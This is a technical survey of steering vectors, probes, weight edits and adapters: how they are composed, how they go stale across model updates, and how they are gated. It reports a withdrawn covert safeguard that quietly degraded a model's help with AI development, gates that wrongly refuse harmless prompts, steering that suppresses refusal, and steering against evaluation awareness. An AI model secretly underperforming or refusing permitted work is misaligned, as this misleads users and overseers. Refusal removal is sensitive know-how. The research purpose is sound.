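# Managing many steering vectors, probes and model edits across model versions

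## The kinds of intervention and what it means to keep a library of them

Developers can change or monitor a large language model without retraining it from scratch. They can push its internal state in a chosen direction while it writes, train a small classifier to detect signs of misuse in that state, alter a few of its weights (the numbers that training sets), or add a small set of new weights alongside the old ones. An *intervention*, or *item*, is one such change or monitor, with a narrow job such as making answers shorter or flagging requests for help with a cyberattack. A *library* is the set of interventions that a developer keeps for one deployed model, together with the data and settings needed to use them.

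A single intervention is fairly easy to maintain, but fifty are harder because they all act on or read from the same model, which the developer will eventually replace. Most research covers one or a few interventions at a time, on open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, so claims about libraries of tens or hundreds are usually extrapolations.

### The residual stream and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of thousands of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream* and its values at a given layer the model's *activations* at that layer. Below, h stands for one such vector.

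Interventions on activations rely on the observation that many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. For example, a model's tendency to refuse a request roughly corresponds to how far h extends along one direction. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept, since models represent the days of the week as a circle. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of methods for adapting models, relies on the weaker claim that approximate linear structure is stable and common enough for interventions to work in practice.

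A *steering vector* is a direction that a developer adds to the residual stream during generation to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The simplest way to find one uses two sets of prompts, D⁺ with the behaviour and D⁻ without it:

v = (mean of h over D⁺) − (mean of h over D⁻)

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a vector for brevity this way. They contrasted prompts that draw long answers with prompts asking for a very brief summary, and recorded h at the last token of the user's message. The calculation gives one vector for each layer, and dividing v by its own length gives a unit direction, d. Applying the vector is then a matter of addition:

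h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the *steering strength*. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) describes steering as adding "a learned bias" to the activations. The term fits because the offset is the same whatever the model is processing.

Projection is the other common operation. It removes whatever part of h lies along d:

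h′ = h − d(d·h)

Here d·h is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along d. Suppose a toy stream has two numbers and d = (1, 0). If h is (3, 4), adding 2d gives (5, 4) and projecting out d gives (0, 4). If h is (−1, 4), adding 2d gives (1, 4) and projecting out d gives (0, 4). Addition moves both states by the same amount, while projection moves them by different amounts in opposite directions to the same point.

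### Why a projection folds into the weights

That difference decides whether an engineer can build the operation into the model permanently. A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some intermediate vector z by a matrix W, so its contribution is Wz. Projecting d out of that contribution gives

Wz − d(d·Wz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

where ddᵀ is the matrix that carries out the projection onto d. The expression in brackets does not contain z. An engineer can therefore compute it once, save it in place of W, and run the altered model at no extra cost. Glass and colleagues list the matrices that need the treatment: typically the token embedding, the attention outputs and the last matrix of each feed-forward block. The residual stream is the sum of what these matrices write, so if none of them writes anything along d, the stream has no component along d at any layer.

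The same edit can be scaled down to weaken a behaviour without removing it, using W − a(ddᵀW) with a between 0 and 1, or reversed to amplify it, using W + a(ddᵀW). Amplification multiplies what is already in the activations, so it cannot introduce a feature that is absent from them.

A constant offset does not fold in this way. The replacement matrix W′ would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + αv for every z. When z is zero, the left side is zero but the right side is αv, so no such matrix exists. Glass and colleagues conclude that activation addition cannot go into the weights. This argument applies only to matrices, however. Some layers also have a bias, a fixed vector added after the multiplication, and an engineer can put αv there if the offset should apply to every token. Many open models, including the Llama family, have no bias at those points, so someone would have to change the architecture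 slightly to add one.

A projection folded into the model's weights is saved in the model file and needs no special serving software, but it is always on. A vector that the serving software adds at run time can be turned on or off for each request.

### Probes, edits and adapters

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property of the input or output. It reads the residual stream without changing it. A linear probe scores an activation vector h by taking its dot product with a weight vector w of the same length. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes h from one fixed layer near the middle of the model, averages w·h over all the tokens in a prompt, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold τ. Probing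 adds little compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway. More elaborate probes replace w with a small neural network, or use the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging.

The threshold sets the probe's *operating point*, its false-positive and true-positive rates in use. Papers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so two probes with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false positives once someone picks a threshold.

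A *model edit* is a targeted change to the weights meant to alter one fact or behaviour. It replaces W with W + ΔW, and the methods differ in how they choose ΔW. The folded projection above is a model edit with ΔW = −ddᵀW, so the categories overlap, and a developer can use the same direction as a steering vector or to edit the weights.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights, trained for one task and attached to a base model that stays fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which computes (W + BA)z, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter for it of rank 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) has about 131,000. The arithmetic resembles that of a model edit, but the developer stores B and A separately from W and can detach them.

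| Kind | What it does | Basic form | Effect on the base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reads activations | w·h + b, compared with a threshold | None |
| Steering vector | Adds to or projects activations | h + αv, or h − d(d·h) | None, unless folded in |
| Model edit | Changes weights | W + ΔW | Permanent, unless the developer keeps a copy of W |
| Adapter | Attaches weights | W + BA | None while B and A stay separate |

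### What an item depends on

Each of these objects has little meaning apart from the *checkpoint*, or saved state of a model's weights, that it was made for. A steering vector is a list of numbers, and it represents brevity, for example, only because of how that checkpoint arranges its activations. The same is true of a probe's w. An edit or adapter is a correction to particular matrices, computed or trained with those matrices in place.

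Each item also belongs to a specific place in the model. The difference of means gives a separate vector for each layer, and a developer has to choose which vector to apply and where. The position in the text can matter too. Glass and colleagues measured h at the last token of the user's turn. Which token that is depends on the chat template, the formatting that marks where each turn starts and stops.

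A library also has to record how strongly to apply a direction. When steering for brevity, Glass and colleagues found in early tests that amplifying with a = 1 in every layer produced degenerate text. They switched to a separate strength for each layer, tuned to shorten answers while disturbing the model's output probabilities as little as possible. For that one behaviour, a library has to store a direction and a schedule of strengths, and the schedule is only optimal for the model they tuned it on.

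The threshold τ is the equivalent setting for a probe. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set by minimising a weighted mix of false positives and false negatives, with the heaviest weight on false positives in harmless traffic. Someone with other priorities would keep the same w and choose a different τ. They also found that probes trained from different random starting points varied enough to make it worthwhile to train many and keep the best. A retrained probe may therefore not match the one it replaces, even with the same data and model.

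A developer who has an item's training data (the contrasting prompts or labelled examples) and training code can rebuild it on another model, whereas the vector alone fits only one checkpoint. The data also limits what an item can do. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the model had not changed.

### Kinds of update

An *update* is any change to the model under the library. The word covers very different events.

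Quantization stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory and time. It requires no retraining and leaves the layers and dimensions unchanged. Glass and colleagues warn that it may still damage embedded steering at least as much as fine-tuning does, though they did not test this.

Fine-tuning trains the existing model further, on example answers or on feedback. The architecture stays the same and every old vector still fits, so an item that no longer works can still load without an error. Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning could bring back a behaviour they had suppressed by editing the weights, even though the edit itself remained almost unchanged.

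A new release may involve almost anything from a short extra round of training to a complete rebuild, and outside users usually cannot tell which. Releases are also frequent. Anthropic had three in twelve weeks, going by the dates of the safety and capability reports that accompanied them: the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 (June 9), the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (July 24) and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1). A company that wants the same misuse probes on all its models would have to check three sets.

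A new base model is the most drastic change. Its developer trained it from scratch, so its internal coordinates have no shared meaning with the old model's, and the sizes may also differ. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, so a vector from the first cannot be added to the second.

*Staleness* is the loss of a stored intervention's accuracy or effect after any of these updates.

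### What developers are known to run

Probes have the best public record of use. Kramár and colleagues report that Google put misuse probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic began using probes in February 2026 to flag misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 in real time, and Cyber Security News reported six new cybersecurity probes. A month earlier, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) had shown that linear probes improved detection when combined with separate classifier models. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 use a two-stage system. A probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which takes the probe's output into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. OpenAI reports adding probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", to detect cyber abuse of GPT-5.6.

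Adapters are also kept in working libraries. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes three such libraries for its Granite 4.1 models, covering about ten functions in total, and a switching layer that turns individual adapters on and off.

There is little record of steering vectors in user-facing products, and the one clear mention concerns a policy that Anthropic dropped almost at once. The original system card for Fable 5 disclosed a safeguard that would quietly make the model less useful for building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card as saying that the safeguard would work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". PEFT is the family of methods that includes LoRA. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks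 back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected loudly to the secrecy, and that Anthropic apologised within a day of the release and promised to make the safeguard visible. The replacement forwards such requests to a less capable model.

The passage shows that Anthropic considered steering ready for such a job, but it doesn't prove that the company steered a public model, because it lists three methods without stating which of them ran. The restriction was meant for a tiny fraction of requests, so the design also needed a *gate*, a rule or learned function that determines when and how strongly an intervention applies. Anthropic adds in the revised card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, and that the launched version did not increase apparent distress.

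Anthropic uses steering in tests before release. In its work on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, it inhibited the model's internal representations of being under evaluation. It also steered against the model's awareness of being graded, which affected how the model communicated in coding tasks. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) presents an open IBM toolkit for building and comparing steering methods, but it is research software.

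No public account up to December 2026 appears to describe a large library of steering vectors running in a user-facing product. One reason may be low demand. The blogger Goedecke argues that prompting already does most of what simple steering can do, and that only the developer of a closed model can steer it. Such libraries may also exist without anyone having described them publicly. Anthropic, for example, planned for users not to notice its safeguard, and they learned of it from one paragraph in a 319-page document. The largest sets with public numbers are six probes and about ten adapter functions, far fewer than hundreds of items.

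### Interference and staleness

Even small libraries raise the problem of how items affect one another. *Composition* is the application of two or more interventions in the same forward pass, that is, in a single run of the model over its input. *Interference* is a change in one intervention's effect caused by the presence of another. The formulas already show how it can arise. Suppose a developer adds αv at a layer where a linear probe reads. The probe's score becomes

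w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

In the simplest case, with one steering vector and one probe at the same layer, the vector shifts every score by a constant amount unless w and v are perpendicular, so a threshold chosen without steering is now in the wrong place. Later layers are not linear, so the combined effect of several items there may not equal the sum of their separate effects. An item can also have a *side effect*, which is a change to a behaviour it was not meant to touch. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure directly whether adaptations combine without harm, and they rate the evidence for steering methods as mixed.

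The other problem is that an update can break items that worked before it. A developer can test each item on the new model, keep those that still work, and repair the rest in one of two ways. *Re-derivation* rebuilds the intervention on the new model from stored data. *Realignment* fits a map between the old and new models' activations and uses it to transfer the old intervention. How much of a library needs repair depends on the kind of update, and it differs between probes and the other items, steering vectors and edits.

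## What happens when several steering vectors are added at once

The simplest way to apply several steering vectors is to add them all to the residual stream. Before running the model, a developer can calculate the length of the combined vector and how far it extends along each behaviour's direction.

### The length of a sum

Let u₁ to uₖ be k vectors of length 1, with the same cosine ρ between every pair. The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (*orthogonal*) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

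Let s be the sum of the vectors. Its squared length, s·s, multiplies out into k² dot products. Of these, k pair a vector with itself and equal 1, and the other k(k − 1) pair two different vectors and equal ρ. So

|s| = √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

The projection of s on any one of the vectors is

s·uᵢ = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The 1 comes from uᵢ itself and the rest leaks in from the other k − 1 vectors.

The sum of ten perpendicular unit vectors has length √10, or about 3.16, and its projection on each vector is 1. Each behaviour gets the push its developer intended, but the total push is more than three times as long as any single one. If the cosine between every two vectors is 0.2, the length rises to 5.29 and the projection to 2.8, so each behaviour gets nearly three times its intended push.

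Averaging k steering vectors applies each one at 1/k of its original strength. The text will probably stay fluent, but the steering may have very little effect.

| Vectors | Cosine | Length of sum | Projection of sum on each | Length of average | Projection of average on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
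| 10 | 0.2 | 5.29 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 45.6 | 20.8 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

In practice, cosines vary from pair to pair. The length formula still holds if ρ is the mean over all pairs, but the projection then differs from vector to vector. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) lists the cosines between an agreeableness vector and the vectors for the other "Big Five" personality traits: 0.33 for conscientiousness, 0.25 for extraversion, 0.37 for openness and −0.55 for neuroticism. Someone building a pleasant assistant would probably lower neuroticism and raise the other four traits. Subtracting the neuroticism vector turns −0.55 into +0.55, so at equal strengths the push along agreeableness is 2.5 times what the developer chose for that trait (1 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.37 + 0.55).

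### Why a longer push makes text incoherent

A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities using exponentials. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which a matrix W turns the activations directly into logits. Steering then gives

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

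As the steering strength α grows, each token's logit changes at its own constant rate. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the tokens whose logits rise fastest eventually take nearly all the probability. Most other tokens become more likely at first, then less likely. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so there is a range of strengths where steering works before the probability collapses onto a few tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same rise and fall. In the theory, the peaks also depend on the prompt, so no single α can be ideal for every prompt.

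In this simplified model, adding several vectors has the same effect as adding their sum as a single vector. Each vector may be well within its own safe range while the sum is outside the safe range for the combination.

Real models have a second problem because more layers process the activations after the addition. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that the addition doesn't keep the steered activations close to those the model learned to turn into fluent text. When they drift away in length or direction, the text becomes repetitive and its *perplexity* rises. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and natural text usually scores low. Some methods rescale the steered activation to its original length, but that doesn't restore its direction.

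The longest push a model can tolerate depends on the layer, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the push's length by the typical length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. Suppose this ratio is 0.3 for each of several vectors, all perpendicular to the original activation. Transformers usually rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a longer push leaves a smaller share for the original. With one vector, the original activation keeps 96% of its length after rescaling. With ten vectors perpendicular to each other it keeps 73%, and with ten at a pairwise cosine of 0.2 it keeps 53%. With a hundred perpendicular vectors it would keep 32%. These figures are only arithmetic, and no one has measured where a model fails with a hundred vectors.

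Even one vector can make a model's output much less coherent, which leaves little room to add others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many behaviours one at a time and reported an average coherence of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting.

### Experiments with two to five vectors

Early results were poor. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on two-choice questions about myopia (preferring small rewards now), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. After tuning each vector alone, they merged all five into one and injected it at a single layer. They tried eight versions: a sum or a mean, with or without the tuned strengths, and added or subtracted.

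Only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction. The effect on immigration generally reversed, and some mixtures made the model give the same answer to nearly every question. Van der Weij and colleagues got better results by injecting one vector at each of layers 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth seeking then responded about as strongly as they had alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and less reliably. Sycophancy had hardly responded to its own vector even when used alone. At moderate strength, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by only a couple of percentage points.

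Later attempts at plain addition had mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Stolfo and colleagues combined two instruction-following constraints at different layers, but only as a side experiment on one model. Cao and colleagues had partial success adding wealth and power vectors at the same layer.

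A larger test found heavy losses. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built 36 vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions, all-caps emphasis and rhyme, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tuned each vector alone, choosing between layers 16 and 20 and picking the strength that gave the most of the trait while average coherence stayed at 75 or more out of 100. Then they combined vectors in four ways:

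- *Orthogonalized*: remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- *Different layers*: apply each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- *Tuned mean*: multiply each vector by its tuned strength, then average.
- *Unit norm*: scale every vector to length 1, average them, and multiply by one fixed strength.

The table shows the results of steering two traits at once. "Change" is the difference from the traits' scores when each was steered alone. Another language model scored expression and coherence from 0 to 100.

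| Method | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Unit norm at layer 20 was the only setting that kept coherence above the threshold of 75 in both models with only a moderate loss of expression. Expression fell by 20 points in Qwen and 23 in Llama, between a quarter and a third of the single-trait scores, and coherence in Qwen was barely above the threshold. One trait also tended to dominate the other. When Subbiah and colleagues tested up to four traits on summaries and emails, expression kept falling. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below on a scale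 from −2 to 2, and only the unit-norm methods remained coherent.

Two months later, Kang and colleagues reported much better results. They used four models (Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion) and three kinds of vector. One switched the output from English to another language, one made answers shorter, and one weakened the model's tendency to refuse. They tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then combined the vectors at their best settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

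Their score is the harmonic mean of success on each attribute and relevance of the answer, so a combination scores badly if any one part fails. Combining the language and refusal-suppression vectors beat the equivalent written instructions on average in all four models. Combining language and conciseness generally scored below the instructions and varied more across target languages. Combining all three beat the instructions in every model, though with still more variation.

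### Why the results disagree

Kang and colleagues suspect that earlier failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths. There is good reason to think strength contributed. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector for maximum expression above a coherence threshold, which favours settings close to the point where output becomes incoherent. Adding two such vectors can easily push the output past that point. Kang and colleagues instead chose settings that did well on both effect and relevance, which may have left more room for a second vector.

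The unit-norm method has the opposite problem. Its fixed strength on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 was 4, so each vector had a length of 2 with two traits and 1 with four. In the same model, Kang and colleagues used unit vectors at a strength of 6 at layer 14. The two studies steered different attributes, so the comparison is rough, but the unit-norm method's high coherence probably comes from weak steering. This would also explain why its coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added traits. They suggest increasing the strength with the number of traits, which gives the developer another setting to tune.

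Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, saw the same dilution when they mixed vectors deliberately. They averaged two unit vectors for the styles of the film directors Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese. The vectors had a cosine of 0.29, so the formula gives their average a length of 0.80. At high strength, the mixture had a perplexity of about 8 to 9, against roughly 28 and 20 for the two vectors alone. However, low perplexity did not always mean good text, since some of the mixtures produced enormous run-on sentences. A classifier also assigned almost every mixture to Spielberg, even at 75% Scorsese. The Scorsese vector may simply have been weak, since on its own it only brought the classifier to about even odds.

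Evidence conflicts on whether adding vectors at separate layers helps. It helped in the experiments of van der Weij and colleagues, but Subbiah and colleagues got coherence of only 40.5 and 47.7. One possible reason is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an early vector is still largely present when the second one is added, and the total can be just as long as if both were added at the same layer. Subbiah and colleagues also tested little separation, because when both traits had the same best layer, they moved one vector down by a single layer and kept its full strength.

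Steering at an early layer also changes the activations that vectors at later layers are added to. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. With independently trained vectors at different layers, perplexity rose from 9.95 to 27.16, but extraversion only rose from 3.50 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. When they instead trained the vectors in sequence, each on activations already steered by the earlier ones at varying strengths, perplexity was 14.54 and extraversion reached 4.20. But each vector then depends on those trained before it, so replacing an early one in a library may mean retraining all the later ones.

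Using separate layers can let each vector act where it works best. Kang and colleagues found that language steering worked best at an early layer and the other two attributes nearer the middle. Their three-way test succeeded with two vectors at the same layer, so full separation isn't always necessary.

Adding vectors makes results worse within a study, but differences between studies seem to depend more on the kind of vector and its tuning than on the number of traits. Trait expression fell when Subbiah and colleagues went from two traits to four, but Kang and colleagues got better results with three traits than Subbiah and colleagues did with two.

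Differences in testing matter at least as much. Van der Weij and colleagues scored a choice between two answers, and Hoppe and colleagues let the model write only 20 tokens. Kang and colleagues allowed 64 tokens when they combined language steering with refusal suppression, which leaves little room for repetition to build up. In the four-trait results of Subbiah and colleagues, adding traits was not the only cause of the loss, because many of the vectors had already weakened when they moved from the short questions used for tuning to summaries and emails. Their two-trait table avoids this problem because it uses the same kind of short question as the tuning.

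Combined steering vectors did worst on the strictest test. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2026) counted an answer from Qwen3-8B as correct only if it met every constraint exactly, such as being in Spanish and between 10 and 50 words long. Combined steering vectors succeeded 1.6% of the time with two constraints and 0.6% with three, while plain instructions succeeded 90.7% and 83.7% of the time on the same combinations. The paper used one layer and one multiplier for the vectors, so better tuning might have helped. Still, adding a constant vector is a poor way to meet an exact word count, and the steered answers scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality.

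The comparison with instructions in the study by Kang and colleagues also needs care, because both combinations that beat the instructions included refusal suppression. Models often refuse a harmful request even when told to comply, so the instructions did badly there for reasons unrelated to composition. The one combination without refusal suppression, language with conciseness, did worse than the instructions, which models follow easily in that case.

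### Orthogonality as a predictor

Similarity between the vectors is the remaining explanation. Kang and colleagues found cosines close to zero between all three kinds of vector and suggest that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to be added successfully. The language and conciseness vectors, which combined less reliably, had a slight positive cosine in late layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-suppression vector made language steering worse only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal-suppression vector in late layers.

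The paper calls this preliminary support, which seems right. The overlap between language and conciseness was small and appeared in layers after those where the vectors were added. It was also larger for languages that need more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length. The conciseness score counts tokens, so it could penalise those languages even if the vectors didn't interfere with each other.

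*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a model can express two orthogonal traits at once if the second vector has a moderate fixed strength. If the traits have a positive cosine similarity, the second vector can be weaker, because the first already steers the model partly toward the second trait. Suppressing one trait while keeping the other becomes harder as the cosine similarity rises.

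Making vectors orthogonal does not reliably fix the problem. The orthogonalized method had the lowest coherence of all methods in Qwen, at 36.8, although it falls back on different layers when the two traits have different best layers. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, removing all overlap between personality vectors substantially weakened their effect, probably because the shared part carries something both traits need. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that correlated trait vectors still combined well, with predictable effects on related traits. Hoppe and colleagues found lower cosines after training vectors in sequence, but that training also exposed the vectors to shifted activations, so the lower cosines may not explain the improvement.

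Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. In July 2024, a post titled *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* described hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, each of which made the model answer with code. An optimiser searched for vectors that were orthogonal at layer 8 but had similar effects at layer 16. This is possible because the layers in between are nonlinear.

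Averaging the first 20 of these vectors removed the effect. The average may simply have been too short, since the length formula gives the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length only 22% of the length of each. The original coding vector had length 7, and some of the later ones stopped working when shortened to that length. The post does not report a test of the average restored to full length, so it's unclear whether the effect disappeared because the average was too short or because the vectors interfered with each other.

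Two random directions in a high-dimensional space also tend to have a low cosine, typically about 0.016 in absolute value for 4,096 dimensions. A developer can use cosines to spot pairs of vectors that will push each other's behaviours too far, but a near-zero cosine does not show that a pair will work together. Raj also found that cosines only modestly predict how steering one behaviour changes another.

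### From four vectors to hundreds

Apart from the average of 20 coding vectors with similar effects, these experiments combined at most five steering vectors, so any claim about hundreds is an extrapolation. If a model tolerates only a fixed total push, switching on a hundred perpendicular vectors of equal strength limits each to a tenth of that total. Hoppe and colleagues also note that the safe strength of each trait falls as more become active. The shortened coding vectors suggest that a vector at a tenth of its strength may have no visible effect.

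The vectors in a large set are also unlikely to all be perpendicular to each other. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a set of 275 vectors for roles that a model can play. In Gemma, 4 dimensions account for 70% of the variation among them, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. If subtracting their average leaves vectors of equal length, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of those vectors must be at least about 0.35 in Gemma, 0.24 in Qwen and 0.15 in Llama.

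If a developer switched on ten of the Gemma vectors, with positive and negative cosines mixed at random, the leakage onto each vector from the other nine would typically be about 0.35 × √9, or roughly 1, which is as large as the vector's own push. These vectors all represent roles. A library that mixed language, length and tone would probably spread over more dimensions, but a library of a hundred personality traits or writing styles might not.

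The published experiments are more relevant to a large library if it uses only two or three vectors per request. A gate could keep the number that low, and the total change to the activations would then be in the range that researchers have tested. The developer would still have to know which vectors are safe to combine. Kang and colleagues tested two pairs and one triple, but a hundred vectors make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each may need its own strengths.

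## Applying each intervention only when it is needed

Most requests need only a few of the items in a library. A vector that shortens answers doesn't help when someone asks for a long report, and a vector for refusing weapons questions doesn't help in a conversation about cooking. Some designs use a gate that reads the model's activations and selects the items for each request. In others, the application specifies the items, and the design only determines how they are combined.

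### Testing the prompt before steering

The simplest gate is a yes-or-no test on the prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Each rule has two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, for refusal in most of their experiments. The condition vector c represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests. To find c, they collect prompts of that type and others, and average the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. They then take the direction along which these averages vary most.

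When a prompt arrives, the software compares h at one chosen layer with the projection of h onto c:

h′ = h + αv if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Here sim is the cosine and θ is a threshold. The projection lies along c, so the score is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function, which changes the score. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose layer 7 and a rule that triggers refusal when the score is *below* 0.048. If the score meets the condition, the software adds v at its own set of layers from then on.

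According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal, the official implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. This check takes little compute, but it cannot trigger the intervention later if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Without the gate, the same vector made models refuse harmless prompts as well.

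Conditions can also be combined. For example, a rule can trigger refusal if a prompt is about hate speech *or* legal advice. Both conditions control the same refusal vector, so a prompt that meets both receives it only once. Rules with different vectors can both act on the same prompt. When Lee and colleagues combined rules that added refusal for some topics with rules that removed it for others, the added refusals often became less effective because the rules could conflict.

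Adding a rule requires a new condition vector and a new threshold search, but the old vectors don't change. Lee and colleagues trained each topic's condition against prompts from the other topics in their set, so the old gates weren't trained on any topic added later. The developer should at least test them on the new topic's prompts.

### When the gate is wrong

Other researchers' tests of CAST differ on how often it misfires. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to three models, which then scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. Without steering, they had scored 79% to 96% on the easier set and 44% to 67% on the harder one. Sheng and colleagues believe that the gate misclassified maths problems as malicious prompts, which made the models refuse. Maths problems probably resemble neither the harmful prompts nor the everyday instructions used to set up such a gate, so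 they may fall on either side of its threshold.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tuned CAST on separate validation prompts and found much less damage to general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Sheng and colleagues had also used, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. But they also looked at prompts close to the ones the gate was meant to catch. For each model, they took 50 harmful prompts it had answered and generated ten similar but harmless prompts from each. Five kept the structure of the harmful prompt and five reused its alarming words.

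| Model | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | Harmless neighbours not refused, unsteered | Harmless neighbours not refused, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.07 | 97.1% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.52 | 98.8% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B | −1.16 | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.44 | 98.6% | 82.4% |

On Llama, the gate made more mistakes on prompts with the same structure, and on Gemma it made more on prompts with the same words. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed both problems.

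A gate can also stay shut when it should open. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) used CAST to make models less toxic. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST lowered the toxicity score from 18.5% to only 14.1%, while an ungated steering vector lowered it to 4.5%. Perplexity and MMLU under CAST were almost identical to the unsteered model's, which suggests that the gate seldom opened. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAST beat the ungated vector. How well CAST works seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the threshold is tuned.

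### How misfires add up

CAST raised refusals of harmless prompts by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points in the three models for which Lee and colleagues list exact figures. A misfire rate of 1% on ordinary prompts is therefore realistic for a fairly good gate, and may be acceptable for a single intervention.

Suppose a library has 100 items, and each item's gate wrongly opens on 1% of prompts, independently of the others. The average number of unwanted items per prompt is 100 × 0.01 = 1. About 37% of prompts (0.99¹⁰⁰) get no unwanted items, another 37% get exactly one, and 26% get two or more. These are added to the items the prompt needs, so a request that needs two vectors will often run with three or four.

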